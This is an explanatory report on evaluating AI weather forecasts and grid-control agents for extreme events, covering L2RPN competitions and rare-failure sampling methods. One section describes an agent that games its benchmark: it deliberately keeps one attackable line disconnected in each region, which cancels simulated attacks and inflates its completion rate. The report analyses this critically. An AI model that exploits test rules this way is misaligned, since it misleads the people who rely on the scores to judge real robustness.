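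must be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of a record and a 1 percent chance of beating it by 3 degrees, it implies that one record in ten will be that large. The second condition checks whether this holds over many records. Developers can also add a penalty for poor tail calibration to the loss that a model minimises in training.

### Probabilistic models and the record heat of 2022

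*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made from 12 hours to five days ahead. The study compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 with 64 members and WeatherGen with 56, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. It counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

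Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the observed heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based members even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

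These miss rates cover only the days when records fell, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to them too. An ensemble whose members ranged over 30 degrees would miss almost no records. In a milder example, Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical method, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. Its miss rate dropped to between 9 and 16 percent, as low as WeatherNext 2's, but it then forecast records too often. Many weather services make such corrections before issuing forecasts, so the uncorrected ensemble's miss rate of 39 to 45 percent exaggerates the gap that most users would notice.

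The proper scores give a fairer comparison. In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24 percent better than that of the raw physics-based ensemble. WeatherGen's was 21 percent better, and the corrected ensemble's was 14 percent better. The AI models also had the best tail calibration. About 97 records occurred for every 100 that WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied. For the raw physics-based ensemble, 148 occurred for every 100 implied, so its probabilities were too low. For the corrected ensemble, 72 occurred, so its probabilities were too high.

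The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records in some of the forecasts. To resolve the disagreement, the team compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. At lead times of about three days, the AI models' Brier scores for station records were 7 to 19 percent better than those of the physics-based ensemble. But 50 to 52 percent of station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. These figures are probably more relevant than the 9 to 17 percent to a utility that plans for local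 temperatures.

The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since raised the resolution of its ensemble. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not settle whether AI models can extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in London may already appear in the training data for Madrid. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 had also trained on data up to 2021, while the records in this test date from 2017 or earlier. Some temperatures counted as records in 2022 may therefore have had precedents at the same location in its training data.

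### Larger margins, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by using records from 1979 to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, raising the threshold in steps beyond the old record. The steps were measured in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes for that month. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted scores for heat were 18 to 34 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record, and 55 to 62 percent better at two standard deviations beyond it.

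About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's gain for heat at the record threshold came from cases without a record, in which it gave less probability to record heat. When records did occur, it did about as well as the physics-based ensemble. The gain is therefore weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears. Fewer false alarms help an operator who pays for extra plants after each warning, but they do not mean that the operator will get better warning of record heat.

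The evidence for records broken by wide margins is also limited, because only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by two standard deviations, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. At this threshold, the physics-based ensemble implied about eight times as many cases as ERA5 contained, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast records too rarely. The two studies used different reference data, grids and thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that part of the AI advantage may come from a mismatch between the physics-based model's climate and ERA5's.

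The gains were more convincing for cold, which matters most to grids that struggle in winter. In the 203 cases that beat the old record by two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score two days ahead was 0.38 degrees, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74. Results for wind were mixed. For wind records beaten by the same margin, WeatherNext 2's Brier score ten days ahead was 21 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble's, and one of the other AI models was worse than the ensemble at every lead time and threshold. Physics World reports that the team from the original study of records is now testing probabilistic models too.

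### From weather scores to grid decisions

None of these studies measured whether the forecasts would have improved an operator's decisions. They score weather forecasts at separate points and times, but a power shortage depends on how cold a whole region gets and for how long. A demand model can also fail in extreme cold even when the temperature forecast is right, as PJM's neighbours found in Winter Storm Elliott.

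In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) used GraphCast and FourCastNet weather forecasts to predict power outages in 2,491 US counties one to five days ahead. They then considered a hypothetical utility that sent repair crews to the counties with the highest predicted risk, and measured what share of the actual outages occurred there.

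Adding data on soil, vegetation and snow improved the outage predictions by 17.5 percent one day ahead, but made no significant difference to the share of outages that fell in counties with crews. Crew placement depends only on which counties rank highest, and the predicted probabilities can become much more accurate without changing that list much. Golkar and colleagues attributed the gap between the two results to the part of the new data that describes fixed features of each county rather than conditions before the storm.

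They also found that analysts can easily overstate such a tool's skill by calculating soil moisture up to the time of the outage instead of the time of the forecast. The figure then includes rain from the storm itself. This mistake inflated the apparent skill of the land data by 42 to 53 percent.

Golkar and colleagues predicted outage severity using ranges that should have contained the outcome 90 percent of the time, but for outages caused by tropical cyclones, the ranges contained it only 47.6 percent of the time. Golkar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a change in the mix of hazards, since major hurricanes were more common in the test year than in the year used to set the ranges. Setting separate ranges for each type of hazard corrected most of the problem and made the ranges only 11 percent wider. But the hazard labels came from storm reports compiled after the event, so a utility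 could not have used this correction when deciding where to send its crews.

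## Simulated emergencies for AI agents that reroute power

Other tools recommend what operators should do about a forecast problem. When a line overloads, operators can sometimes relieve it by rearranging the connections at a nearby substation, which reroutes power without changing the output of any power plant. This is cheap, but there are too many possible arrangements to check one by one. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE and its partners have held competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), for programs, known as agents, that choose such actions in simulated emergencies. Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a reward, such as actions that keep the grid running for longer.

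A real grid may face only a few severe storms in a decade, while a simulator can produce hundreds of emergencies on demand. The design of these simulated emergencies determines how much evidence an agent's success in them provides about its performance in a real storm.

### What an agent can observe and change

The competitions run on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. Each test simulates one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line, the power produced and consumed at each point, and how long any line has been out of service. It can then disconnect or reconnect lines, rearrange a substation, or change the output of power plants.

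A substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. The substation acts as a single junction when everything is on one busbar, and moving some connections to the other splits it into two junctions, which changes the paths power can take. A substation with 10 connections has 2^10 possible assignments, but half mirror the other half, leaving 512 distinct ones. Across the whole grid, agents in 2020 could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, not counting power plant settings. They could simulate an action before taking it, but future demand and the next line failure were uncertain.

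A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, which may start a cascade. The test ends early if any customers lose power.

The 2020 score for each week ran from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100. An agent earned 0 for doing as well as a program that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 20 more for reducing operating costs, which no agent managed. The final score was the average over 24 weeks, so agents with the same score can differ widely in how often they black out the grid. An agent that completed 18 weeks and scored 0 in the other six would average 60, the same as an agent that scored 60 every week but blacked out the grid in all 24.

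### An opponent that disconnects lines

One of the two tracks in 2020 tested robustness to sudden line failures. Omnes, Marot and Donnot added an opponent, a program that disconnected one line for four hours at a random time each day (*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, 2020). They used an opponent because simulating each possible line loss in turn, as control rooms do, would take too long to repeat for every future hour and every possible action. The opponent chose among ten lines and was more likely to pick those more heavily loaded than usual. The designers selected lines that also went out of service for maintenance, so agents would already have experience of losing them.

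The winning agent, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, scored 59.26, and the runner-up scored 46.89. A baseline supplied by the organisers, an expert system with rules written by engineers, scored about 25. Every agent failed to complete the same 9 of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. Marot and colleagues later judged that four of the nine were difficult but possible with switching alone, and that three also needed changes in power plant output. The other two looked nearly impossible without voltage control or load shedding, which the competition did not allow.

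In one of those two weeks, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at 6 a.m. on 11 December. Baidu's agent, the only one to survive the attack, took 20 actions over the next four hours, some in combinations of three to five that human operators would find hard to analyse. It failed after a later attack that the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. An agent's success in a hard emergency is therefore poor evidence that it will manage an easier one.

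Omnes and colleagues also reran several agents with and without the opponent. One of them came from an earlier 2020 competition that had no attacks:

| Agent | Trained with the opponent | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, robustness track | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Agent from the earlier competition | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
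| Baseline that only reconnects lines | No training | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent that had not trained against an opponent lost two-thirds of its score once a single line failed each day. Omnes and colleagues warned that one agent was too few for a firm conclusion about training. Still, the result is a clear case of distribution shift, and the new condition was much milder than an ice storm. The other agents faced the same opponent in the test as in training, and it attacked the same ten lines on the same daily schedule. Their scores therefore do not show how they would have coped with an unfamiliar opponent.

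A further test measured how well each agent had prepared the grid for a failure. At every step, the team simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked for overloads before the agent could respond, giving the most weight to the worst losses. Baidu's agent did best, while the agents in second and third place did about as well as the baseline that only reconnects lines, despite their much higher competition scores. Those two agents probably relied on correcting overloads after an attack. Doing so would not satisfy the N-1 rule, so an operator could not accept an agent on its survival score alone.

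### Unfamiliar shares of wind and solar power

The other 2020 track used a larger grid with 118 substations and varied the share of renewable generation. According to slides by Marot (2022), agents trained on five energy mixes with renewable shares from 10 to 30 percent. The tests used shares of about 17, 22, 27 and 32 percent, so only the last was outside the training range, by about 2 percentage points.

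Baidu won again, with 51.06. A simple expert system that simulated 200 selected actions came second with 49.32, so machine learning added little here. At least one agent completed each week with 17 or 22 percent renewables, but there were seven weeks with higher shares that no agent completed. Three of these seven appeared impossible because the grid already had many overloads when the week began. Extrapolation doesn't explain the failures at 27 percent either, because that share was within the training range. This track shows that agents struggled when wind and solar output was high, but it provides very little evidence about conditions far from the training data. The 2022 competition was set further in the future. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022) based it on RTE's scenarios for France's future energy system.

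### Warning the operator before failing

An agent that sometimes fails may still be useful if it warns the operator in time. The 2021 competition tested this on the grid from the robustness track, which has 36 substations according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Under the rules described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), an agent could raise an alarm naming which of three areas of the grid trouble would start in. To discourage constant alarms, the designers gave the agent an attention budget. Each alarm used one point, and the budget refilled by 1.5 points a day but could not exceed three.

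An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, because a later one would leave the operator no time to study the problem. The best time was 35 minutes before. For an alarm raised Δ minutes before the failure, the score was

100 × [1 − ((Δ − 35) / 25)²] × F

where F was 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints this formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit the squared version.) A week without a failure earned 100 points, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. Alarms made up 30 percent of the final score and operation the other 70.

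The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks and scored 57.45 and 47.63 overall. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Their individual scores imply that only one of these nine alarms named the right area. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent raised an alarm just 10 minutes ahead, which was too late to count. These late alarms often came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. The agents were thus least able to warn of sudden failures.

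The winning agent raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it kept the grid running, and announced five failures in time. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would have had to investigate them all. The scoring did little to discourage frequent alarms, since an agent that survived the week received full marks however many it raised. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

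They also found that failures become harder to predict as agents get better at avoiding them. In another test, on 24 month-long scenarios, they gave two agents a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid alarms in 14 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an expert system that simulated many actions. The expert system resolved many of the overloads itself, so the rule used up its alarm budget on needless alarms. When the rule also simulated the loss of each attackable line, the numbers rose to 21 and 13.

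RTE's scoring code (2023) still includes alerts, which it combines with operating cost and the use of renewable energy. TU Delft reports a winning score of 58.98 in that year's competition in Delft, but changes in scoring make that score hard to compare with earlier results.

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents survive much more often, at least on small grids. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested an agent modelled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. Their grid had 14 substations and 20 lines, and each scenario lasted 28 days. The best version survived 98.43 percent of the steps on average, compared with 10.5 percent for doing nothing. It used the simplest reward tested, based only on whether the grid survived.

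The 98.43 percent is an average of survival times, not the share of scenarios the agent completed. Zetto and colleagues report a standard deviation of 515 steps, or almost two days. Both figures would result if about 6 percent of the scenarios had ended in a blackout nearly eight days early and the rest had run to the end. The average also comes from the best point in each of four training runs, so it is a somewhat optimistic estimate of how a finished agent would perform.

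The European project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control, and has defined broader tests. CORDIS's summary of the project for the year to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Programs called perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project measures resilience by how well a system recovers after a disturbance, which is more informative than whether it survived. The summary does not include the tested agents' scores.

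Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) list an alarm function among the components of AINETUS, the project's open-source grid assistant. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* mentions alerts to the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy.

The most detailed recent numbers come from *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), which describes an entry to the 2026 L2RPN challenge. The grid has 118 connection points, 186 lines and 62 generators. A simulated opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions, and it attacks each region about once every 32 hours, for two hours on average. The agent combines optimisation with simulations of the next ten minutes, and its final version has no learned component. It completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test, or 91 percent.

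The agent completed 184 of 208 weeks and scored 72.93 in an earlier round. In the final test it completed five more weeks but scored only 64.39, and the team has not yet found the reason. Because the score fell even though the agent avoided more blackouts, a report on an agent should include both measures.

The team tried adding learned components, including models that predicted whether the grid would survive a line failure 3 to 17 hours later, but none had a detectable benefit. Simpler classifiers trained on the same survival data were only slightly better than chance at identifying safer actions. When one of two candidate actions led to survival and the other did not, they ranked the right one higher 57 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that looks ten minutes ahead can therefore do well in these tests even though danger later in the day remains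 hard to predict.

### How one agent avoided the attacks

This agent avoided most attacks by exploiting a rule in the benchmark. If any attackable line in a region is already out of service, the opponent cancels its attack on that region. The agent therefore deliberately kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid was not too heavily loaded. The team measured the effect in 764 simulated weeks of its own:

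| Agent | Weeks completed (of 764) | Attacks that took place |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 706 | 62 |
| Same, but without deliberately opening lines | 679 | 2,378 |
| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

Because there were only 62 attacks, at least 702 of the 764 weeks had none. The agent used the same method in the final test, so most of those 208 weeks were probably free of attacks too. The 91 percent completion rate therefore mainly measures how well the agent handled ordinary congestion and planned outages. The second row is more informative about robustness to attacks, since the agent faced about three per week and still completed 89 percent of the weeks.

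The last two rows show that the rule can distort a comparison. Reconnecting a line as soon as possible is normally good practice, but here it exposed the region to another attack, and an agent that did only this completed fewer weeks than one that did nothing. In an ice storm, though, losing one line does not protect its neighbours. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report all this and point out that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the redundancy their agent gives up.

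### How the attacks differ from a storm

Artelys, one of the 2023 winners, argues in its *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) that unexpected failures force agents to develop strategies robust to worst-case scenarios. However, the opponents in these competitions were not designed to produce worst cases. In 2020 and 2021 they disconnected one line at a time. In 2026 each of the three regions had its own opponent, so attacks could overlap, but only by chance. If each region is under attack for 2 hours in every 32, or 6.25 percent of the time, all three are under attack together for 0.0625³ of the time, or about two and a half minutes a week, even if the agent does nothing to prevent it. A storm, by contrast, disables many lines within a few hours because the failures share a cause.

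The attacks also produce few combinations of line failures. They never disable two lines in the same region at once, although neighbouring lines are the most likely to be hit by the same storm. The three regions have 6, 10 and 6 attackable lines, so attacks can produce only 156 of the 17,205 possible pairs in a grid with 186 lines, less than 1 percent.

The opponents also do not attack power plants. Plant failures were PJM's main problem in Winter Storm Elliott, and rerouting power cannot make up for a shortage of generation. Under the 2020 and 2021 competition rules, any loss of supply ended the test, so an agent could never practise load shedding, the decision that mattered most in Texas in 2021. Such a benchmark cannot show whether an agent would recommend cutting off the right customers early enough to save the rest of the grid.

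Other simplifications make the agents' task easier. They receive complete and correct data at every step, whereas a storm can disable sensors and communications. Their trial simulations also use much the same equations as the test, so the grid rarely responds differently from what an agent predicted.

The organisers set the severity of the tests partly to suit the competition. For 2020, they selected 24 weeks, two from each month, to represent the various problems operators face. In 2021, Marot and colleagues wanted an opponent that was unpredictable but not too aggressive, since a harsher one could make the game unrealistic and discourage participants. These choices were sensible for a competition, but the scenarios were not drawn from the frequencies of real storms, so a completion rate of 91 percent does not estimate the chance of surviving a real event.

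Random attacks can also miss weaknesses that a deliberate search would find. Other researchers trained an attack program against several L2RPN winners and succeeded even without access to the agents' internal workings.

### What controlled trials can establish

The designers can reply that simulation allows controlled comparisons that real storms do not. Grid2Op can test every agent under the same demand, weather and schedule of attacks, and repeat the same simulated week after each software change. Shared tasks also let research groups compare their methods, which was one aim of *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op with help from major grid operators.

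In the 2026 entry, Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed one component of their agent at a time and reran the same 764 simulated weeks. Without the component that prepares for scheduled outages, the agent failed in 23 weeks that it had previously completed and completed 6 that it had previously failed. If the component had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand trials. Operators would need many years of real emergencies to learn as much about one component, and the grid and the software would have changed by then.

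More trials also make the estimated failure rate more precise. With 19 failures in 208 weeks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's failure rate is about 6 to 14 percent. For the 2021 winner, with 8 failures in 24 weeks, it is about 18 to 53 percent. Both intervals apply only to other weeks produced in the same way. Within that limit, the 208-week test gives a far more precise estimate than the seven major heat and cold events counted by FERC could.

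These trials provide their strongest evidence when an agent fails. An agent that blacks out the grid after losing a single line, despite perfect data and familiar attacks, has failed a test easier than a real storm. Passing is weaker evidence, but designers could strengthen it by testing agents on types of attack withheld from training, much as Sun and colleagues withheld the strongest cyclones from a weather model. For example, an agent trained on single failures could face clusters of neighbouring lines and power plants that fail within an hour. Designers could then report the number of blackouts at each level of severity instead of one average. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest going further by using an opponent that adapts its timing and targets to cause the greatest loss of supply.

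## Searching for rare combinations of equipment failures

Opponents that attack at random miss most of the dangerous combinations of failures because there are so many to try. A standard test grid with 39 buses has 46 branches (lines and transformers), which give 1,035 possible pairs of outages and 15,180 triples. A grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, needed 2.7 seconds to check every pair on the 46-branch grid and more than three hours to check every set of six. At the speed of their pair calculations, checking the 10,000-line grid would take a day and a half for pairs and more than 13 years for triples, and the actual times would be longer because each calculation is slower on a larger grid. Operators would also have to repeat the work as conditions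 changed, because an outage that is harmless at low demand can be serious at high demand.

### The cost of random sampling

Suppose an analyst wants to know the probability *p* that a random hour brings a severe blackout. The direct approach, known as Monte Carlo simulation, is to simulate *n* random hours and count the share with a blackout. The typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

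√((1 − p) / (np))

If the probability of a blackout, *p*, is 1 in 100,000, estimating it with an error of 10 percent requires about 10 million runs, because the analyst needs roughly 100 simulated blackouts and almost every run ends without one. At one second per run, the job takes 116 days.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the real probability of an outcome *x*, and g(x) is the probability with which the analyst samples it, the estimate is

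p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a blackout and 0 if it does not. The ratio f/g is the run's weight.

Suppose a blackout occurs only if lines A and B fail in the same hour. A fails with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.001, independently, so the probability of a blackout is 1 in 100,000. The analyst simulates the grid with each line failing in half of the runs. Both lines then fail in about a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 0.00004, to correct for the raised failure rates. A quarter of 0.00004 is 0.00001, the correct probability. This method needs about 300 runs for an error of 10 percent, compared with 10 million if the lines fail at their real rates.

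A poor choice of *g* can produce a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose losing lines C and D together also causes a blackout, with a probability of 4 in 100,000, but the analyst does not know this and leaves C and D at their real failure rates. The true probability of a blackout is now 5 in 100,000, but there is a 99 percent chance that C and D never fail together in 300 runs. In that case, the analyst will report about 1 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 10 percent. If C and D do fail together in a run where A and B survive, that run has a weight of nearly 4, and the estimate jumps to more than 1 percent, over 200 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many repeated studies, but a single study will probably give a figure that is far too low.

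Calculating the weights also requires knowing *f*, and no choice of *g* corrects an error in *f*. For example, if B fails only in storms that also bring down A, the real probability of losing both is 0.001, 100 times the figure that assumes independence.

### Estimating very rare overloads

In *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017) designed a sampler for grids that can fail in thousands of ways. The power on a line depends on the difference in voltage phase angle between its ends. They estimated the probability that this difference would exceed a limit on at least one line as demand and wind output varied.

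In their simplified model, the probability of each violation is easy to calculate. Adding these probabilities gives a total, μ̄, that is too high because it counts a state with two violations twice. To correct it, the sampler picks one violation at random, choosing likelier ones more often, and draws a random grid state in which that violation occurs. It then counts all the violations in that state, *S*. The estimate is

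μ̄ × average of 1/S

If two violations each have a probability of 1 in a million, μ̄ is 2 in a million. If a fifth of the sampled states contain both, the average of 1/S is 0.9, and the estimate is 1.8 in a million. Every sample contains at least one violation, so the estimate cannot be zero. The weights also have an upper limit, which prevents the jumps in the example above.

The team tested the method on a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak. The model has 2,383 buses, 326 of them with random demand or generation, and 5,772 limits. With the loosest limit, 10,000 samples gave a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ with a standard error of 0.24 percent. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 5 × 10²⁷ samples for the same precision. The method worked about as well on a model of much of the European grid.

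A rival method searches outwards from the grid's normal state in random directions. It was almost exact on a simple two-dimensional problem, but on 200 problems with 20 to 500 dimensions, its estimates were usually below a known lower limit on the true probability, in one case by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Owen and colleagues could detect these errors because the probabilities in their problems have simple upper and lower limits, which are usually not available for a simulation of a full cascade.

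The Polish result is precise only within its model. If the grid had taken on a new random state every second since the Big Bang, an event with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ would have had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of occurring even once. Faulty relays and human error are far more likely to cause trouble. The team also assumed that flows respond linearly and that demand and wind follow a normal distribution, which assigns very little probability to extremes.

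### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event in stages, so the analyst does not need to choose a sampling distribution. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) applies it to shortages of generation. The analyst sets a series of levels, such as spare capacity below 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 gigawatts, and runs the simulation until some runs pass the first level. The method then copies those runs, continues them with new random events, and repeats this at each level. The probability of a shortage is the product of the shares that pass each level:

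P(shortage) = P(below 8) × P(below 6, given below 8) × … × P(below 0, given below 2)

If a tenth of the runs at each of the five levels pass, the estimated probability is 1 in 100,000. About 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in total, would give an error of roughly 10 percent if errors at different levels are independent.

Splitting works well when a failure develops gradually and the analyst can measure how close the grid is to it. It helps much less if the grid can go from healthy to collapsing in one step, for example because of a hidden relay fault, since there is then no intermediate level at which to select runs for copying. For cascades, *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) uses a sequential form of importance sampling and cites earlier studies that applied splitting to blackouts. *The impact of a network split on cascading failure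 processes* (2017) notes that such simulations, though indispensable, give little physical insight into how severe blackouts develop.

### Searching for the worst case

An analyst who wants a dangerous case, not a probability, can use optimization. The usual formulation imagines an attacker who chooses which *k* lines to remove and an operator who then limits the damage:

maximum over outages of [minimum over operator responses of (load shed)]

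*Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (Ji, Khanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-level structure, known as network interdiction. If a solver finds the exact optimum, no other set of *k* outages is worse in that model. Faster approximate searches can find a severe case but cannot rule out a worse one.

The worst case may be too unlikely to matter. Suppose losing one pair of lines would cut off 5,000 megawatts but has only a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year, because the lines are far apart. Losing another pair, which shares a set of towers, would cut off 800 megawatts and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The second pair's expected loss is 1,600 times larger. A worst-case search would find the first pair, while a good probability estimate would mostly reflect the second.

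The *instanton*, the most probable state that causes a failure, combines the two goals. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes finding it by optimization and then sampling around it. This approach still works only if the optimization has found all the important routes to failure, as the example with lines C and D shows.

Optimization can also help explain why a simulated grid collapses. A standard power-flow calculation fails to converge in these cases and gives little indication of the cause. *Multi-Period Sparse Optimization for Proactive Grid Blackout Diagnosis* (Ma, Sen Biswas et al., 2025) describes a method that searches for the smallest set of places where extra power would restore a workable solution. The method takes an average of about 200 seconds per scenario on grids with more than 2,000 buses.

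### Screening for secondary overloads

*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) combines importance sampling with a surrogate model to study a common fault in which one of a line's three phases touches earth. Protective equipment opens that phase and closes it again a fraction of a second later, usually with no lasting effect. Occasionally, the disturbance overloads a distant line or transformer, and the overload persists after the first line has recovered, which can start a cascade.

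A detailed simulation of the 240-bus model of the western North American grid takes about half a minute for each simulated second, while the surrogate takes about 0.19 seconds for a whole run. The team fitted the surrogate's two parameters to 1,150 detailed simulations, which covered faults on 25 lines at 46 levels of power injection. On 25 other lines, with a longer interruption than in the fitting data, the surrogate's error in the state of the grid averaged about 10 percent. An unfitted version had errors of 24 to 40 percent.

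The sampler first used 5,000 runs to identify which of 329 lines, and which interruption lengths, led to the most overload. It then estimated the probability that the total overload time across all lines would exceed a threshold within ten seconds of a fault. The last column compares the variance of a single run under the two methods, and values above 1 mean importance sampling had the lower variance.

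| Overload time above | Importance sampling | Plain Monte Carlo | Variance per run, plain ÷ importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.60% (30,000 runs, 1.2 hours) | 5.61% (125,000 runs, 6.1 hours) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 s | 2.63% (45,000 runs, 2.0 hours) | 2.64% (175,000 runs, 8.8 hours) | 2.18 |
| 5 s | 0.77% (110,000 runs, 5.5 hours) | 0.79% (250,000 runs, 12.6 hours) | 1.42 |
| 10 s | 0.27% (160,000 runs, 7.9 hours) | 0.29% (300,000 runs, 15.4 hours) | 0.50 |

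Importance sampling was faster at every threshold, partly because the team gave it fewer runs. For the rarest event, its standard error was about 7 percent of the estimate, compared with 3.4 percent for plain Monte Carlo. It would have needed about twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo to be as precise. The sampler had learned to produce large overloads in general, not those just above a particular threshold. An event with a probability of 0.3 percent is also common enough for plain Monte Carlo to work, so the study does not test importance sampling on the rarer events where it should help most.

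The two columns of estimates agree closely, which shows that both methods sampled the same surrogate correctly. This is no evidence that the surrogate's probabilities match those of the detailed simulation, and Almada and colleagues list that comparison as future work. A 10 percent error in the state of the grid could greatly change the probability of an overload if many cases lie near the limit. The researchers also applied the surrogate to 329 lines after fitting or testing it on only 50, and they assumed a distribution for the length of interruptions instead of measuring one.

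The most practical output is a map that gives, for each initial fault, the probability of a lasting overload on each monitored line. Engineers can use it to decide which faults to study in the detailed simulator. The map takes hours to produce, so it is not yet suitable for real-time use.

### Reconstructing the outages behind a storm

Importance sampling and worst-case search can both produce combinations of failures that no storm would cause. Ji and colleagues instead started from actual storm damage. Public US records give the number of customers without power in each county every 15 minutes but do not identify the transmission lines that failed, so the team searched for sets of line outages that would reproduce the regional pattern of lost load.

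Their method treats each line's status as a number between 0 and 1 instead of simply off or on. It adjusts these numbers step by step to reduce the squared difference between simulated and observed losses, then converts them into probabilities and draws sets of outages. The result is a ranked list of scenarios. In tests with invented outages, the team knew which lines had failed:

| Test grid | Squared error left unexplained | True outages in the best scenario |
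|---|---|---|
| 73 buses | 0.02% | 2 of 5 |
| 300 buses | 1.38% | 6 of 27 |
| 240 buses | 4.52% | 0 of 20 |

The scenarios fitted the data very well but contained few of the right lines. On the 240-bus grid, only two of the 13 regions had lost any load, leaving only two non-zero figures for choosing among 205 lines. Many different sets of outages can match so little information. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend using the whole ranked list rather than the best scenario alone. The list is ranked by how well each scenario fits the data, not by how likely a storm is to cause it.

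The team then applied the method to a storm that hit the central California coast on 24 December 2025, using a synthetic model of the state's grid with 4,313 candidate lines. The best scenario had 33 outages and left 23 percent of the squared error unexplained, but it reproduced only 43 percent of the total lost load.

The target for lost load is doubtful. The method attributes all lost load to transmission lines, although storms also damage local distribution lines. The team also assumed that each customer uses 41.6 kilowatts, the sum of the average consumption of a household, a business and an industrial site. Most customers are households, which average only about 0.7 kilowatts in the team's data, so this assumption probably exaggerates the lost load many times over. The California scenarios usefully demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about which lines failed.

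### AI agents and the 1,035 pairs

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could carry out such a search on the 46-branch grid under eight slightly different operating conditions. An agent could check 80 of the 1,035 pairs with an exact calculation in the benchmark's simplified model, and had two quick ranking tools to help it choose which ones. It then had to submit a ranked list of 20 pairs. The benchmark counted how many of the 20 most severe pairs the agent had both checked and submitted.

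| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs | Severity of the worst pair checked, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of heavily loaded branches | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
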